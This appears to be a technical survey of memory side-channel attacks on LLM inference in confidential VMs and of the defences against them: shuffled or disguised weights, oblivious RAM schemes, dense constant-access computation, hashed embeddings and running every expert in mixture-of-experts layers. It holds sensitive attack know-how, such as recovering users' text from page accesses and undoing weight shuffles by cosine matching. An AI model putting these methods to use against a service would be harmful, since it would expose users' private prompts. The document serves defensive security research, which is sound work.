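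Private fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to prevent matching. The host can compare two columns by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two unrelated columns of 4,096 random weights would typically score about ±0.016, so a column that fine-tuning has changed only slightly stands out clearly. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this to undo secret shuffles of fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and ViT. It paired each readable vector with the public vector closest to it in direction, with more than 98% accuracy. Multiplying each vector by a secret number did not prevent this, because it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

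Those models are much smaller than the ones that Jo and colleagues attacked. Zhu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for models of that size. To test whether one model descends from another, they matched hidden units by cosine similarity across 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. The matches agreed with the true order strongly enough to identify all 69 related pairs, and one of the descendants had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) had already matched the neurons of separate networks from their weights alone so that the networks could be combined, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes standard ways to solve such matching problems.

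Defenders have tried stronger disguises for weights that an attacker can read. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which mixes a random vector into the weights to change their directions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) then broke it and several others in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. They offer a replacement but have tested it only against their existing attack, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and do not claim that it is secure in general.

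This contest arises because those systems send weights to an untrusted GPU, which needs them unencrypted to multiply with them. A CVM that runs the whole model on its own processor can avoid it with ordinary encryption, since nothing outside the CVM needs to read the weights. If the operator moves part of a layer to an unprotected GPU to save time, the host can read the columns sent there and match them again.

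### Where the key and the order are kept

It is safest to shuffle and encrypt the model on a machine the operator trusts, before anything goes to the cloud. The operator then uploads the encrypted file and gives the key only to a CVM that passes remote attestation. During attestation, the processor signs a measurement of the CVM's code and configuration, and the operator's key server checks the signature before releasing the key.

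The CVM does not need to know the permutation, because the reordered model runs as it is. The operator can therefore delete the record of the original order, but might keep a copy offline because a later adapter for the feed-forward layers would have to follow the shuffled order. In the schemes that *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes, the operator scrambles the weights in advance, and the protected part of the machine has to hold the secret permutation to use them.

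Shuffling inside the CVM is riskier. If the guest starts from the public file and copies its columns one by one to new places, the host can see each copy as a read from a page whose contents it knows, followed by a write to another page. This page-access trace would reveal the order that the shuffle was supposed to hide. No one appears to have published such an attack, but it would use the same observations that SparSEEty uses at loading.

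The disk format can also fail when a CVM writes the file itself. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports that eight confidential-computing systems accepted the header of an encrypted disk without checking it properly. The header specifies the cipher, and LUKS2 permits a "null" cipher that leaves data unchanged. A host could edit the header so that the guest would write its secrets to the disk unencrypted while still treating the disk as secure. A shuffled model written to that disk would be protected only by the shuffling, which moves it from the bottom right of the table to the bottom left.

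A file that the operator had encrypted elsewhere would be less exposed, because with the null cipher the guest would read the ciphertext as weights and the model would produce nonsense. Trail of Bits recommends that the guest copy the header into protected memory and check it there with a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that the host cannot forge. Operators can also include the header in the attestation, so that the key server refuses a CVM with the wrong settings. By the end of October 2025, seven projects had released fixes, and Trail of Bits knew of no real-world attacks.

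### Keeping the weights secret

An operator can also try to keep the model secret from the host. The host would then know that neuron 5,000 had fired but not which tokens make it fire. Companies that adapt a public model to their own data may think they already have this protection, since nobody else has their version.

Jo and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices, called adapters, to add to them. They used rank-8 adapters, which have 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, or 0.4% as many as the matrix itself. They fine-tuned models this way to write personalised news headlines, then attacked each one using only the public base model.

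The attack needed more neurons with an adapter than the 100 that were enough without one. On the airline reviews, four of the five models reached a BLEU score of at least 0.9845 when the researchers watched 200 neurons. The fifth, OPT-6.7b, reached 0.9103 with 400 neurons.

This was a fairly weak test of private weights. The adapters changed only the attention layers, so every feed-forward weight was identical to the public one, and the change reached the first feed-forward layer only through the single attention step before it. Jo and colleagues did not try adapters on the feed-forward layers, larger adapters or full fine-tuning. Heavier training would probably make the attacker's predictions less accurate, although the matching experiments suggest that fine-tuned weights stay close to the originals in direction. The result shows that a small private adapter is poor protection, but not how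 much private training good protection would need.

Keeping secret which public model a service runs is an even weaker defence. Jo and colleagues argue that an attacker can identify the model by fingerprinting, which means inferring its architecture from side channels or its behaviour from queries, though they did not do this themselves. A host without query access would have only the side channels, but it sees how much data the guest loads and may be able to count the layers and the pages in each. Few public models will share all of those numbers. Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assume that their attackers can identify the base model.

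A model that a company trained from scratch and never released is a harder target because attackers have no public copy to find. For this case, Jo and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers trained an imitation of the victim model, but this requires query access. The protection ends once someone copies the weights. The operator would then have to train another model to replace them, whereas changing the neuron order only requires rewriting the file.

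## How oblivious RAM hides which data are read

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) does not depend on keeping anything about the model secret. The host may have a copy of the weights, know where every neuron was stored at the start, and send the service as many prompts as it likes. The program makes new random choices at every access, so the addresses the host sees follow the same distribution whichever neurons the program needs. Profiling relies on a link between text and pages that lasts from one request to the next, and ORAM leaves none. For this reason, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use ORAM to protect the tokeniser in *OTRO*. They assume that the attacker already knows the layout of the tokeniser's tables, since chosen queries can reveal it.

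### What "oblivious" means

Oblivious RAM comes from work on software piracy. In *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995) call a machine oblivious if its sequences of memory accesses are equivalent for any two inputs with the same running time. They show that any program can run this way, with a slowdown that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the memory size.

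Later work usually defines obliviousness for a list of requests, each of which reads or writes one block of data. Let $A(\vec{y})$ be the sequence of memory accesses that the host observes when the program makes the requests $\vec{y}$. Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Path ORAM*, call an ORAM secure if

$$|\vec{y}| = |\vec{z}| \;\Longrightarrow\; A(\vec{y}) \approx A(\vec{z})$$

where $\approx$ means that no feasible computation can tell the two apart. The ORAM must also return the right data, except with negligible probability. Reading one neuron's weights a hundred times must therefore look the same as reading a hundred different neurons' weights once each. The host cannot learn which block the program wants, when it last used that block, or whether it is reading or writing.

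*Stronger Lower Bounds for Online ORAM* (2019) shows that some schemes satisfy the original definition even though they reveal the program's accesses. That definition requires traces to be alike only for inputs with the same running time, so a scheme can avoid the requirement by giving different inputs different running times. Comparing inputs with the same number of requests instead prevents this.

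### Scanning everything

The simplest oblivious method is a linear scan. To fetch block $a$ out of $N$, the program reads all $N$ blocks in order and keeps the one it wants. It must also hide the moment at which it keeps a block, because an ordinary "if" would run different instructions for that block. It can do this by updating a result $r$ in the same way for every block $B_i$:

$$r \leftarrow (B_i \wedge m_i) \vee (r \wedge \neg m_i)$$

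The mask $m_i$ is all ones if $i = a$ and all zeros otherwise, and the operations are bitwise. After the scan, $r$ holds block $a$, and the processor has run the same instructions for every block.

A scan takes $N$ reads per request, which is acceptable for a small table. *The Pyramid Scheme* (2017), which compares ORAMs for trusted processors, found that scanning was faster than searching a tree when the dataset was small. For one feed-forward layer of Llama-2-7b, though, the program would read all 11,008 columns, or 86 MiB, to get one.

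In *Privacy*, a set of lecture notes on ORAM, Shi considers a more efficient method, which is to store the blocks in a secret random order and read only the one needed. This is the shuffle that Jo and colleagues propose for the model file. Shi notes that it is perfectly safe if the program reads each block only once. If the program reads a block again, it returns to the same place, so the host can count how often it reads each block and see which blocks it reads together. An ORAM therefore has to move a block after reading it, or keep it somewhere else until the next shuffle.

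### Square-root ORAM

In Goldreich and Ostrovsky's square-root ORAM, the program stores the $N$ blocks and $\sqrt{N}$ dummy blocks, which contain nothing useful, in a secret random order. After first reading a block, the program keeps it in a small separate store called the stash, which has room for $\sqrt{N}$ blocks.

For every request, the program first scans the whole stash. If the requested block is not there, the program reads it from its place in the shuffled array and adds it to the stash. If the block is there, the program reads the next unused dummy from the array instead. The host sees one scan of the stash and one read from the array in either case.

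Suppose there are 16 blocks, with four dummies, and the program requests blocks 5, 9, 5 and 5. It reads the locations of block 5, block 9, the first dummy and the second dummy. The host sees four different random locations, as it would if the program had requested four different blocks, so the secret order stays hidden.

After $\sqrt{N}$ requests the stash may be full, and the program has to rebuild the array. It puts the stashed blocks back, gives every block a new random tag and sorts the array by tag. An ordinary sorting algorithm would reveal the new order through its accesses, so the program uses an oblivious one, in which the positions it compares depend only on the array's size. According to Lee and colleagues, a rebuild takes $O(N \log^2 N)$ time. Spread over the requests between rebuilds, the cost per request is

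$$\underbrace{O(\sqrt{N})}_{\text{scan of the stash}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{read of the array}} + \underbrace{\frac{O(N\log^2 N)}{\sqrt{N}}}_{\text{share of the rebuild}} = O(\sqrt{N}\,\log^2 N)$$

Big-O notation leaves out constant factors, which matter here. If the constant for the rebuild were 1, the rebuild would add fewer block accesses per request than a full scan only for $N$ above 65,536. For the 11,008 neurons of a Llama-2-7b layer, it would add about 18,900 block accesses per request, compared with 11,008 for a full scan. The program would also have to stop and rebuild after every 105 requests. The method is better suited to data that never change, because the program can prepare freshly shuffled copies in the background, as Lee and colleagues do for the tokeniser's tables.

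### Tree ORAM

A tree ORAM avoids large rebuilds by moving a few blocks after every request. The program stores the data in a binary tree whose nodes are buckets, each with $Z$ slots for real or dummy blocks. A table called the position map assigns every block a random leaf. The block may be in any bucket on the path from the root to that leaf, or in the stash, which here holds blocks that do not fit in the tree.

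Path ORAM is a simple version of this design. In a small example, eight blocks, A to H, each hold one neuron's weights, and the tree has eight leaves numbered in binary from 000 to 111. Each bucket has two slots. The digits of a leaf's number give the turns from the root, so the path to leaf 101 passes through the root, bucket 1, bucket 10 and bucket 101. Suppose the program needs block B.

1. The program looks up B in the position map and finds leaf 101. It draws a new random leaf for B, say 011, and records it in the map.
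2. It reads all eight slots on the path to leaf 101 into the stash. They hold B, E, G and five dummies.
3. It uses B's weights.
4. It writes the path back, starting at the leaf, and puts each block as deep as that block's own leaf allows. It fills the empty slots with dummies and encrypts all eight slots again.

The last step is called eviction, because it moves blocks out of the stash and down the tree. In this example it has the following effect:

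| Bucket | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | E | B | B's new path, to 011, shares only the root with this one |
| 1 | B | Empty | No remaining block needs the space |
| 10 | Empty | E | E's leaf is 100, so its path follows this one as far as bucket 10 |
| 101 | G | G | G's leaf is 101 |

The host sees the program read and write the root and buckets 1, 10 and 101. If the program needs B again, it will read the path to leaf 011, which the host has no reason to connect with B.

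The program can safely put B in the root because the root lies on every path. As Shi explains, putting B straight into bucket 011 would reveal B's new path, and the host would recognise B when the program next took that path.

In a tree with $2^L$ leaves, the host sees only one random leaf for each request. The program reveals each choice of leaf once and then replaces it, so the choices are independent. Any particular sequence of $M$ leaves therefore has probability

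$$\left(\frac{1}{2^L}\right)^M$$

whatever the program requested. This argument, from Stefanov and colleagues, makes no assumption about the host's knowledge of the data.

The remaining risk is that the stash overflows and the program loses a block. Stefanov and colleagues prove that with five slots per bucket ($Z = 5$), the probability of more than $R$ blocks in the stash after a given request is at most $14 \cdot 0.6002^R$. Room for 114 blocks brings the probability of overflow below $2^{-80}$. In their experiments, the stash was usually empty between requests, and four slots per bucket were enough.

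### What a tree access costs

Each request reads and writes a whole path, a total of $2Z(L+1)$ blocks, or $O(\log N)$. The example needed 16 block transfers, whereas a scan would have needed only eight reads, but the tree becomes worthwhile as $N$ grows. For 11,008 neurons, with four slots per bucket and the tree height that sufficed in experiments by Stefanov and colleagues, a path has 14 buckets. To fetch one neuron, the program reads 56 blocks and writes 56, compared with 11,008 reads for a scan. However, one token may need hundreds or thousands of neurons.

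The position map adds overhead. For one layer of Llama-2-7b, it takes up about 22 KB, at two bytes per neuron, and the program can scan it. The map becomes large when a large memory is divided into small blocks. *Palermo* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives a size of 2 GB for a map that covers 16 GB of data.

The usual solution is recursion. The program stores the position map in a second, smaller ORAM, that ORAM's map in a third, and so on until the last map is small enough to keep or scan. *The Pyramid Scheme* fits up to 14 positions into a 64-byte block. Packed this way, the map for 11,008 neurons would take up 787 blocks, the map for those blocks 57, and the next five. The program must look up positions in these maps from smallest to largest before it can fetch any weights, because each lookup gives it the path for the next.

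If all the ORAMs use blocks of the same size, recursion can increase the number of blocks transferred per request to $O(\log^2 N)$. Stefanov and colleagues keep it at $O(\log N)$ by using small blocks for the maps, provided that a data block has at least on the order of $\log^2 N$ bits. A neuron's column in Llama-2-7b has 65,536 bits, while $\log^2 N$ is about 180, so recursion would add relatively little. It adds proportionally much more when data blocks are small. In the 16 GB example, Ye and colleagues put the total for Path ORAM at 576 memory accesses for each one the program requests.

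### How cheap ORAM can become

Goldreich and Ostrovsky also proved that an ORAM must slow a program down by at least a logarithmic factor. The proof holds even if all the program's requests are known in advance, but it assumes that the scheme only moves blocks around, without encoding them in cleverer ways, and that the scheme is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

Larsen and Nielsen (2018), in *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!*, removed both assumptions for online ORAM, which has to answer each request without knowing the next. If there are $n$ blocks of $r$ bits, and the program has $m$ bits of memory that the attacker cannot watch, the average overhead is at least

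$$\Omega\!\left(\log\frac{nr}{m}\right)$$

The overhead of oblivious RAM, which is the ratio of the data accessed to the data the program needs, is $\Omega(\log n)$ unless the private memory is very small or nearly as large as the data.

Their proof divides a long run of requests into halves, quarters and so on. Suppose that the first half of a stretch writes new data and the second half reads them back. The second half must then access many memory cells that the first half used, because those cells hold the data. The host can count such accesses. If other request sequences produced far fewer of them, the host could tell the sequences apart, so a secure scheme must produce many for every sequence. The same argument applies to stretches of every length. There are about $\log n$ lengths, and each adds its own accesses, which gives the logarithm in the bound.

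*OptORAMa* (2022) matches the bound up to a constant factor, with $O(\log N)$ overhead averaged over many requests, so better general-purpose schemes can reduce the constant but not the logarithm. The bound does not apply to schemes in which the memory can compute for the program, and some of these have lower overhead, but a CVM's memory only stores data.

Sparse inference differs from the setting of the proof in two ways. The weights do not change, while the proof relies on reading data that the program has recently written. The active neurons are also determined before the program reads the first column of $W_{\text{down}}$, so it can handle a layer's requests together. One scan of Llama-2-7b's 11,008 columns can supply all 5,504 that remain after dropping the smallest half of the activations. That is two reads per useful column, well below $\log_2 11{,}008 \approx 13.4$. The lower bound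 therefore implies high overhead for a general-purpose ORAM, but not necessarily for hiding a layer's accesses.

### When the host watches the ORAM itself

ORAM research usually assumes that a trusted client keeps the stash and position map on its own machine and an untrusted server holds the tree. In a CVM, the program, stash, position map and tree are all in guest memory, where the host can watch accesses to any of them, and only the processor's registers are hidden from it.

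A program that looked up a neuron directly in the position map would undo the protection, for the same reason as with a lookup table for scattered columns. The cache line it accessed would narrow the request to 32 of the layer's 11,008 neurons.

The program therefore has to access the ORAM's own data obliviously as well. Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) call this double obliviousness in *TENNOR*, a system for training sparse networks under Intel TDX, and credit the term to an earlier system, Oblix. The program scans the position map and stash from end to end and selects entries without branching. If the map is large, the program can put it in another ORAM instead of scanning it. The stash scan has to cover the stash's full capacity even when the stash is empty, because a shorter scan would reveal how many blocks it held. If the stash has room for 114 blocks, scanning it roughly doubles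 the 112 block transfers of the tree access described above.

Eviction is harder to hide because Path ORAM collects a whole path in the stash and then chooses the deepest possible place for each block, which depends on the block's secret leaf. A naive oblivious version would read every block in the stash for every slot on the path. With 56 slots and up to 170 blocks, it would make 9,520 block reads, almost as many as a scan of the whole layer. Sorting the blocks obliviously would take fewer reads, but still far more than reading the path itself.

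Circuit ORAM replaces this step. When the program reads a path, it takes out only the requested block and puts it in the stash. It then evicts blocks along other paths, which it chooses in a fixed public order. For each eviction, it scans the blocks' leaf numbers to plan the moves, then goes down the path once, carrying one block at a time. In the example with eight blocks, B would go into the stash with its new leaf, 011. If the next eviction path led to leaf 100, the program would move B from the stash to the root, pick up E there and carry it down to bucket 100. It would access every bucket on the way, including those where it had nothing to pick up or put down.

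Circuit ORAM needs private space for only a constant number of blocks, and its sequence of operations does not depend on where the blocks are. Lee and colleagues chose it as the tree ORAM in their comparison because its eviction is oblivious. *The Pyramid Scheme* had to implement it from scratch because existing versions were simulations that hid only the accesses to the tree.

Careful source code may not be enough, because a compiler can turn a branch-free selection back into a branch if it expects the result to run faster. Qu and colleagues claim obliviousness for their algorithm but not for the whole compiled program. An operator would need to check the machine code, including any libraries that handle secret indices.

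### When encryption reveals which blocks moved

In Path ORAM, the program encrypts every slot with fresh randomness each time it writes a path, so an observer cannot tell unchanged blocks from replaced ones. The processor in a CVM already encrypts memory, but whether a developer can safely omit the program's own encryption depends on whether the host can read the ciphertext.

It would not be safe on the AMD systems that Yan and colleagues attacked, where rewriting a slot with the same contents produces the same ciphertext. After the access to B in the example, the host would see that the root and buckets 1 and 10 had changed but bucket 101 had not. It could infer that the requested block was not in the leaf bucket, which it could not have learned from the addresses alone. Over many requests, the host could use such clues to learn which blocks the program had used recently.

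A neuron's weights are especially easy to recognise because they never change. Yan and colleagues moved pages to a single address, and a host that did the same could in principle follow one neuron's column from bucket to bucket, even if the program kept giving it a new leaf.

The program can prevent this by encrypting each block itself, with a new random value at every write, before the block reaches memory. The processor then encrypts different contents each time. Obelix and MC-ORAM both address this problem. The problem does not arise under Intel TDX, because the host cannot read the ciphertext.

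### The number and timing of accesses

ORAM hides which blocks the program requests but not how many. The definition covers only request sequences of equal length. In a sparse feed-forward layer, the program makes one request for each active neuron, so the host can count the active neurons for every token and layer.

How much this count reveals depends on the model. If the program always drops exactly half the activations, as the modified Llama-2-7b does, the count is always 5,504 and the host learns nothing from it. In a ReLU model, the count varies with the token. In OPT-6.7b, an average token activates about 242 neurons per layer. If the neurons were independent, the count would typically vary by about 16 either way and carry about 6 bits of information. Identifying a token takes up to 15.6 bits, so one count would not be enough. However, the host would get a count from every layer and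 could combine them with the model's predictions. It is not clear how much text the host could recover this way.

The operator can hide the count by padding it with dummy requests up to a fixed number. If that number is too low for some token, the program must either leave out active neurons, which changes the output, or exceed the limit and reveal that it did so. A compromise is to round the count up, for example to the next multiple of 100. Under the same assumption of independence, this would bring more than 99% of OPT-6.7b's tokens to exactly 300 requests per layer, with about a quarter more accesses. Real neurons tend to be active together, so the counts probably vary more, and the operator would have to measure them before choosing a limit.

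Other parts of the model need less padding. The program makes one request per token to the embedding table, so the count reveals only the number of tokens. A mixture-of-experts layer also makes a fixed number of requests per token if its router always chooses the same number of experts. Lee and colleagues found that the number of tokeniser lookups depends almost entirely on the prompt's length, and that padding removes nearly all of the remaining leak, although the length itself stays visible.

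Timing is a separate leak, which both Stefanov and colleagues and Qu and colleagues exclude from their security guarantees. The host sees when each access happens, so the program must do the same amount of work between accesses regardless of the data. For example, it must multiply the dummy column after a dummy request and discard the result, because skipping the multiplication would shorten the gap before the next access and reveal that the request was padding.

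## Reading the same weights for every input

If a program reads the same weights in the same order whatever the user types, the host can record every access and learn nothing about the wording. Let $A(x)$ again be the sequence of accesses that the host observes, here while the program handles a prompt and its answer $x$. The program then satisfies

$$|x| = |x'| \;\Longrightarrow\; A(x) = A(x')$$

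The two traces are identical, whereas oblivious RAM only makes them impossible to tell apart.

The operator then doesn't need to keep the weight order secret or hide any random choices. An attacker who has the weights and can send any number of prompts still cannot build a profile, because all texts of a given length produce the same trace. Finer-grained observation doesn't help either, since the addresses are the same whether the attacker observes pages, cache lines or the memory bus. The operator can test this property by running the program on different texts of equal length and comparing the recorded accesses.

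Reading the same weights for every input adds a little work for an embedding table and a moderate amount for a sparse feed-forward layer, but it can multiply the work of running a mixture-of-experts model several times over.

### Turning sparsity off

Jo and colleagues call this the straightforward defence against their attack. The figure for the speed-up the operator would lose, up to two times, comes from Deja Vu, a 2023 system that predicts which neurons will be active and so skips part of the up projection as well. SparSEEty exploits only the skipping in the down projection. An operator who had never used a predictor would lose less.

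Counting weights gives a rough estimate of the saving. A layer of OPT-6.7b has about 201 million weights, a third of them in the down projection. Skipping 98.5% of that third saves 33% of the layer's reads, close to the 32% cut in computation that Jo and colleagues cite for this model. In Llama-2-7b the down projection is a smaller share of the layer and the program skips only half of it, so the saving is smaller.

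| | OPT-6.7b | Llama-2-7b with half the activations dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a layer's weights skipped, down projection only | 33% | 11% |
| Weight reads after turning sparsity off | 1.5 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| Share skipped with a perfect predictor for the rest of the feed-forward layer | 66% | 33% |
| Weight reads after turning sparsity off | 2.9 times as many | 1.5 times as many |

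Memory speed usually limits LLM inference, as Jo and colleagues note, so reads are a reasonable guide to time. The real loss may be smaller, since scattered reads tend to be slower than sequential ones and using a predictor means reading its weights too.

Reading the same weights for every input requires fewer extra reads on a busy server. If the server processes several users' tokens together, it already needs a column when any of those tokens activates the neuron. If neurons activate independently half the time, four tokens need 94% of the columns. But for OPT-6.7b, 32 tokens would need only about 38%.

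It is unclear how many operators would lose anything by reading the same weights for every input. Jo and colleagues write that many serving systems already run sparse computation on the CPU, but the systems they cite come from research papers, and they name no commercial service that skips inactive neurons.

Dense software may also be fast enough to make up part of the difference. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, timed several programs running Llama-2-7b on an Intel server. The fastest was IPEX, Intel's extension for PyTorch, which uses the processor's built-in matrix unit and was considerably faster than llama.cpp, on which PowerInfer is built. They did not test PowerInfer, so it is unknown whether dense IPEX would beat it on a sparse model.

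Dense multiplication alone does not make a whole program's accesses constant. Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, checked the rest of the model. Attention and normalisation follow the same steps for every input of a given length. ReLU can leak if the program tests each value with an ordinary "if", but common libraries use vector instructions that avoid the branch. Choosing the most likely next token can also leak, because a simple search branches whenever it finds a new maximum. A branch-free search added less than 0.4% to generation time.

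The program must also read the columns it doesn't need in full. If it tried to save time by touching one byte on every page and then reading only the columns it needs, the host could block each page again after the first touch and see which ones the program accesses a second time.

Other shortcuts can bring the leak back. In speculative decoding, a server guesses several tokens ahead and the full model then checks them. Jo and colleagues cite an attack by Wei and colleagues that distinguishes successful guesses from failed ones and reveals something about the prompt. An operator who wants constant memory accesses has to give up such shortcuts or pad them.

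### Moving the model to a GPU

An operator who wants to keep sparsity can run the whole model on a GPU. This would defeat SparSEEty as published, because reads within the GPU's memory do not touch the CVM pages that the host blocks. But the reads would still depend on the text, and Jo and colleagues leave open whether confidential GPU systems resist side channels of their own.

Splitting the model between the GPU and CPU is less safe. PowerInfer puts the most active neurons on the GPU and leaves the rest to the CPU, so that a GPU with little memory can do most of the computation. Jo and colleagues simulated a GPU with room for half the parameters. They left the less active half of each layer's neurons on the CPU and let the attacker choose which of those neurons to watch.

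For ReluLLaMA-7B, Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, 50 neurons were enough for a BLEU score of 1. Nemotron-3-8B reached 0.9040 with 400 neurons, but OPT-6.7b reached only 0.0296.

The difference arises because, in a very sparse model, the most active neurons reveal the most, and those went to the GPU. Suppose a neuron left on the CPU fires for 0.1% of tokens. Watching it yields 0.011 bits, and 400 such neurons yield at most 4.6 bits, while identifying a token of OPT-6.7b can take 15.6 bits. In Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b, the average neuron fires for about half of all tokens. A neuron from the less active half might still fire for 40%, and watching it would yield 0.97 bits.

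Sparsity alone does not predict how well the split protects a model, though. The attack recovered most of Nemotron's text, although Nemotron is nearly as sparse as OPT-6.7b. When the host watched the whole first layer, the guest stopped 409 times per token for Nemotron and 256 times for OPT-6.7b, out of 16,384 neurons in each.

Even the result for OPT-6.7b may not hold against an attacker who watches more neurons. The CPU half of the model's first layer has 8,192 neurons, and Jo and colleagues give no result for watching more than 400. These neurons fire so rarely that watching many more would cause few extra stops. PowerInfer places neurons for speed, and an operator should not treat that placement as a defence.

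Putting everything on the GPU requires a GPU whose memory the host cannot read. Chrapek and colleagues found that NVIDIA's H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput in confidential mode, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend for the newer H200.

Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX on CPUs had an overhead of 5.5% to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. Much of that overhead comes from virtualisation itself, and TDX added 3% to 7% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. The overhead rose to 12% to 24% when the model ran across two processors.

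These percentages compare each device with itself, so they do not show which is cheaper. Chrapek and colleagues conclude that CPUs with a matrix unit can be more cost-efficient than confidential H100s. Jo and colleagues use this finding to justify their focus on CPUs, but limit it to moderate batch and input sizes, which suit a private assistant better than a busy public service. Chrapek and colleagues ran dense models, so their finding supports using CPUs but not skipping neurons on them.

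### Computing embeddings instead of looking them up

The embedding table leaks even in a dense model unless the program hides which row it fetches. Umar and colleagues found that a linear scan worked best for hiding this in small tables. In one test with recommendation models, which look up short vectors for items such as products, scanning was fastest up to about 3,300 rows, but LLM vocabularies are at least ten times larger.

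Deep hash embedding removes the table lookup altogether. The program calculates the token's vector from the token's number $x$, beginning with $k$ simple hash functions:

$$y_j = \big((a_j x + b_j) \bmod p_j\big) \bmod m, \qquad j = 1,\dots,k$$

The constants $a_j$, $b_j$ and $p_j$ differ for each function, and $m$ is one million. The program scales the results to lie between −1 and 1 and feeds them into a small neural network, whose output is the embedding.

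For example, with $a = 3$, $b = 5$, $p = 11$ and $m = 10$, token 7 gives 26, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 11 and scales to −0.11. Token 8 gives 29, which leaves 7 and scales to 0.56. One such value could not identify a token, but Umar and colleagues used 2,048 functions. Every token goes through the same multiplications with the same weights, so the memory accesses do not depend on the token.

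They tested the method on GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) inside an Intel SGX enclave. Each prompt had 256 tokens and each answer had 128. The table gives the time to first token (TTFT), which covers processing the prompt, and the time for each further token, both in milliseconds.

| Method | TTFT, one prompt | Further token, one prompt | TTFT, 12 prompts together | Further token, 12 prompts together |
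|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 | 37.2 | 3,114.4 | 117.6 |
| Scan of the table | 534.7 | 57.1 | 7,982.0 | 139.6 |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 41,204.9 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 3,980.2 | 126.9 |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 | 3,242.5 | 118.9 |

Over a whole answer, deep hash embedding added between 2% and 5%. Its advantage over Circuit ORAM is clearest in prefill, where the program can compute many embeddings at once, while an ORAM has to fetch them one at a time. For a single user, the two methods' totals differ by less than 1%.

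Unlike the other methods, deep hash embedding changes the model. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune all of GPT-2 medium, since training only the new part did not work well. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only slightly, from 14.6 to 15.0, but they tested no larger LLM, and the operator of a 7-billion-parameter model would have to pay for the fine-tuning. The method also increased memory use by 56 MB, because an LLM's output layer typically shares its weights with the embedding table, so the table has to stay.

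Scanning the whole embedding table for each token may be practical in larger models. The program can do this by multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere. For Llama-2-7b, this takes about 131 million multiplications per token, or roughly 2% of the number the model already performs. For Gemma-7b, which has a larger vocabulary, it is about 9%. These estimates are probably too low for a simple implementation, since scanning the table in GPT-2 medium slowed each token after the first by 53%, although the table makes up only 15% of that model. A scan has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged.

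### What the choice of experts reveals

Reading the same weights for every input is hardest with mixture-of-experts models, because they are designed to skip most of their weights. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of the 64 experts in each layer for each token.

In the prefill stage of inference, the program groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs each expert once, so an observer learns how many tokens each expert received but not which tokens. In the decode stage, the observer sees exactly which experts each new token used.

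The attacker in Ding and colleagues' study was a process on the victim's machine, with less power than a malicious host. It shared a software library with the victim and, in the CPU attacks, a processor core. On the CPU, it identified the experts used in decode with 99.2% accuracy and recovered 92.8% of the answer's tokens. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, it recovered 82.5% of the tokens, which shows that using a GPU does not by itself hide which experts run.

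The attack also inferred private details in healthcare prompts with 99.8% accuracy, but those prompts followed a fixed template, and accuracy fell sharply on freely written ones. Accuracy in recovering answers fell to between 67.8% and 86.3% when the attacker had trained on text from another field. When three other programs competed for the same resources, the share of experts correctly identified on the CPU fell to 81.4%, though a host that blocks pages would not face that noise.

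Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied how much text an attacker could recover from a perfect record of a model's expert choices. They logged the choices directly, without a side channel, from gpt-oss-20b, which uses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. A neural network that decoded each token separately recovered 63.1% of the tokens. Another, trained on 100 million tokens, read the choices for 32 tokens together and recovered 91.2%.

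The experts chosen for a token could plausibly carry enough information to identify it. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so each layer's choice carries at most 15.1 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the total over all layers at no more than 206 bits, and identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes 17.6 bits. The choices overlap heavily between layers, but the margin is wide.

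The 91.2% figure applies more directly to answers than to prompts when the host watches page accesses. Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder needs to know which experts each token used, and a program that groups tokens by expert does not reveal this during prefill. They also did not measure accuracy on sequences of hundreds of tokens, or with some layers missing.

### What running every expert would cost

If a layer has $E$ experts and normally uses $k$, running all of them multiplies the experts' work by $E/k$. The rest of the model costs the same as before. If the experts account for a fraction $f$ of the normal work, the total grows by a factor of

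$$(1-f) + f\,\frac{E}{k}$$

*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives the experts' share of the computation as $f = 85.7\%$ for GenomeOcean-MoE, a DNA sequence model that uses two of the eight experts in each layer. Running all eight would take $0.143 + 0.857 \times 4 \approx 3.6$ times as much computation. If the fraction were the same in gpt-oss-20b, the factor would be 7. Ding and colleagues put the saving from using only six experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite at 85%, so running all of them would take 6.7 times as much computation.

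Reading every expert adds fewer extra reads during prefill than during decoding. If gpt-oss-20b routed tokens evenly across its experts, a 32-token prompt would use almost 99% of the experts in each layer, so reading the rest would add little. The number of tokens sent to each expert would still leak, however. Running every expert on every token would hide it, but would require all the computation that routing normally avoids.

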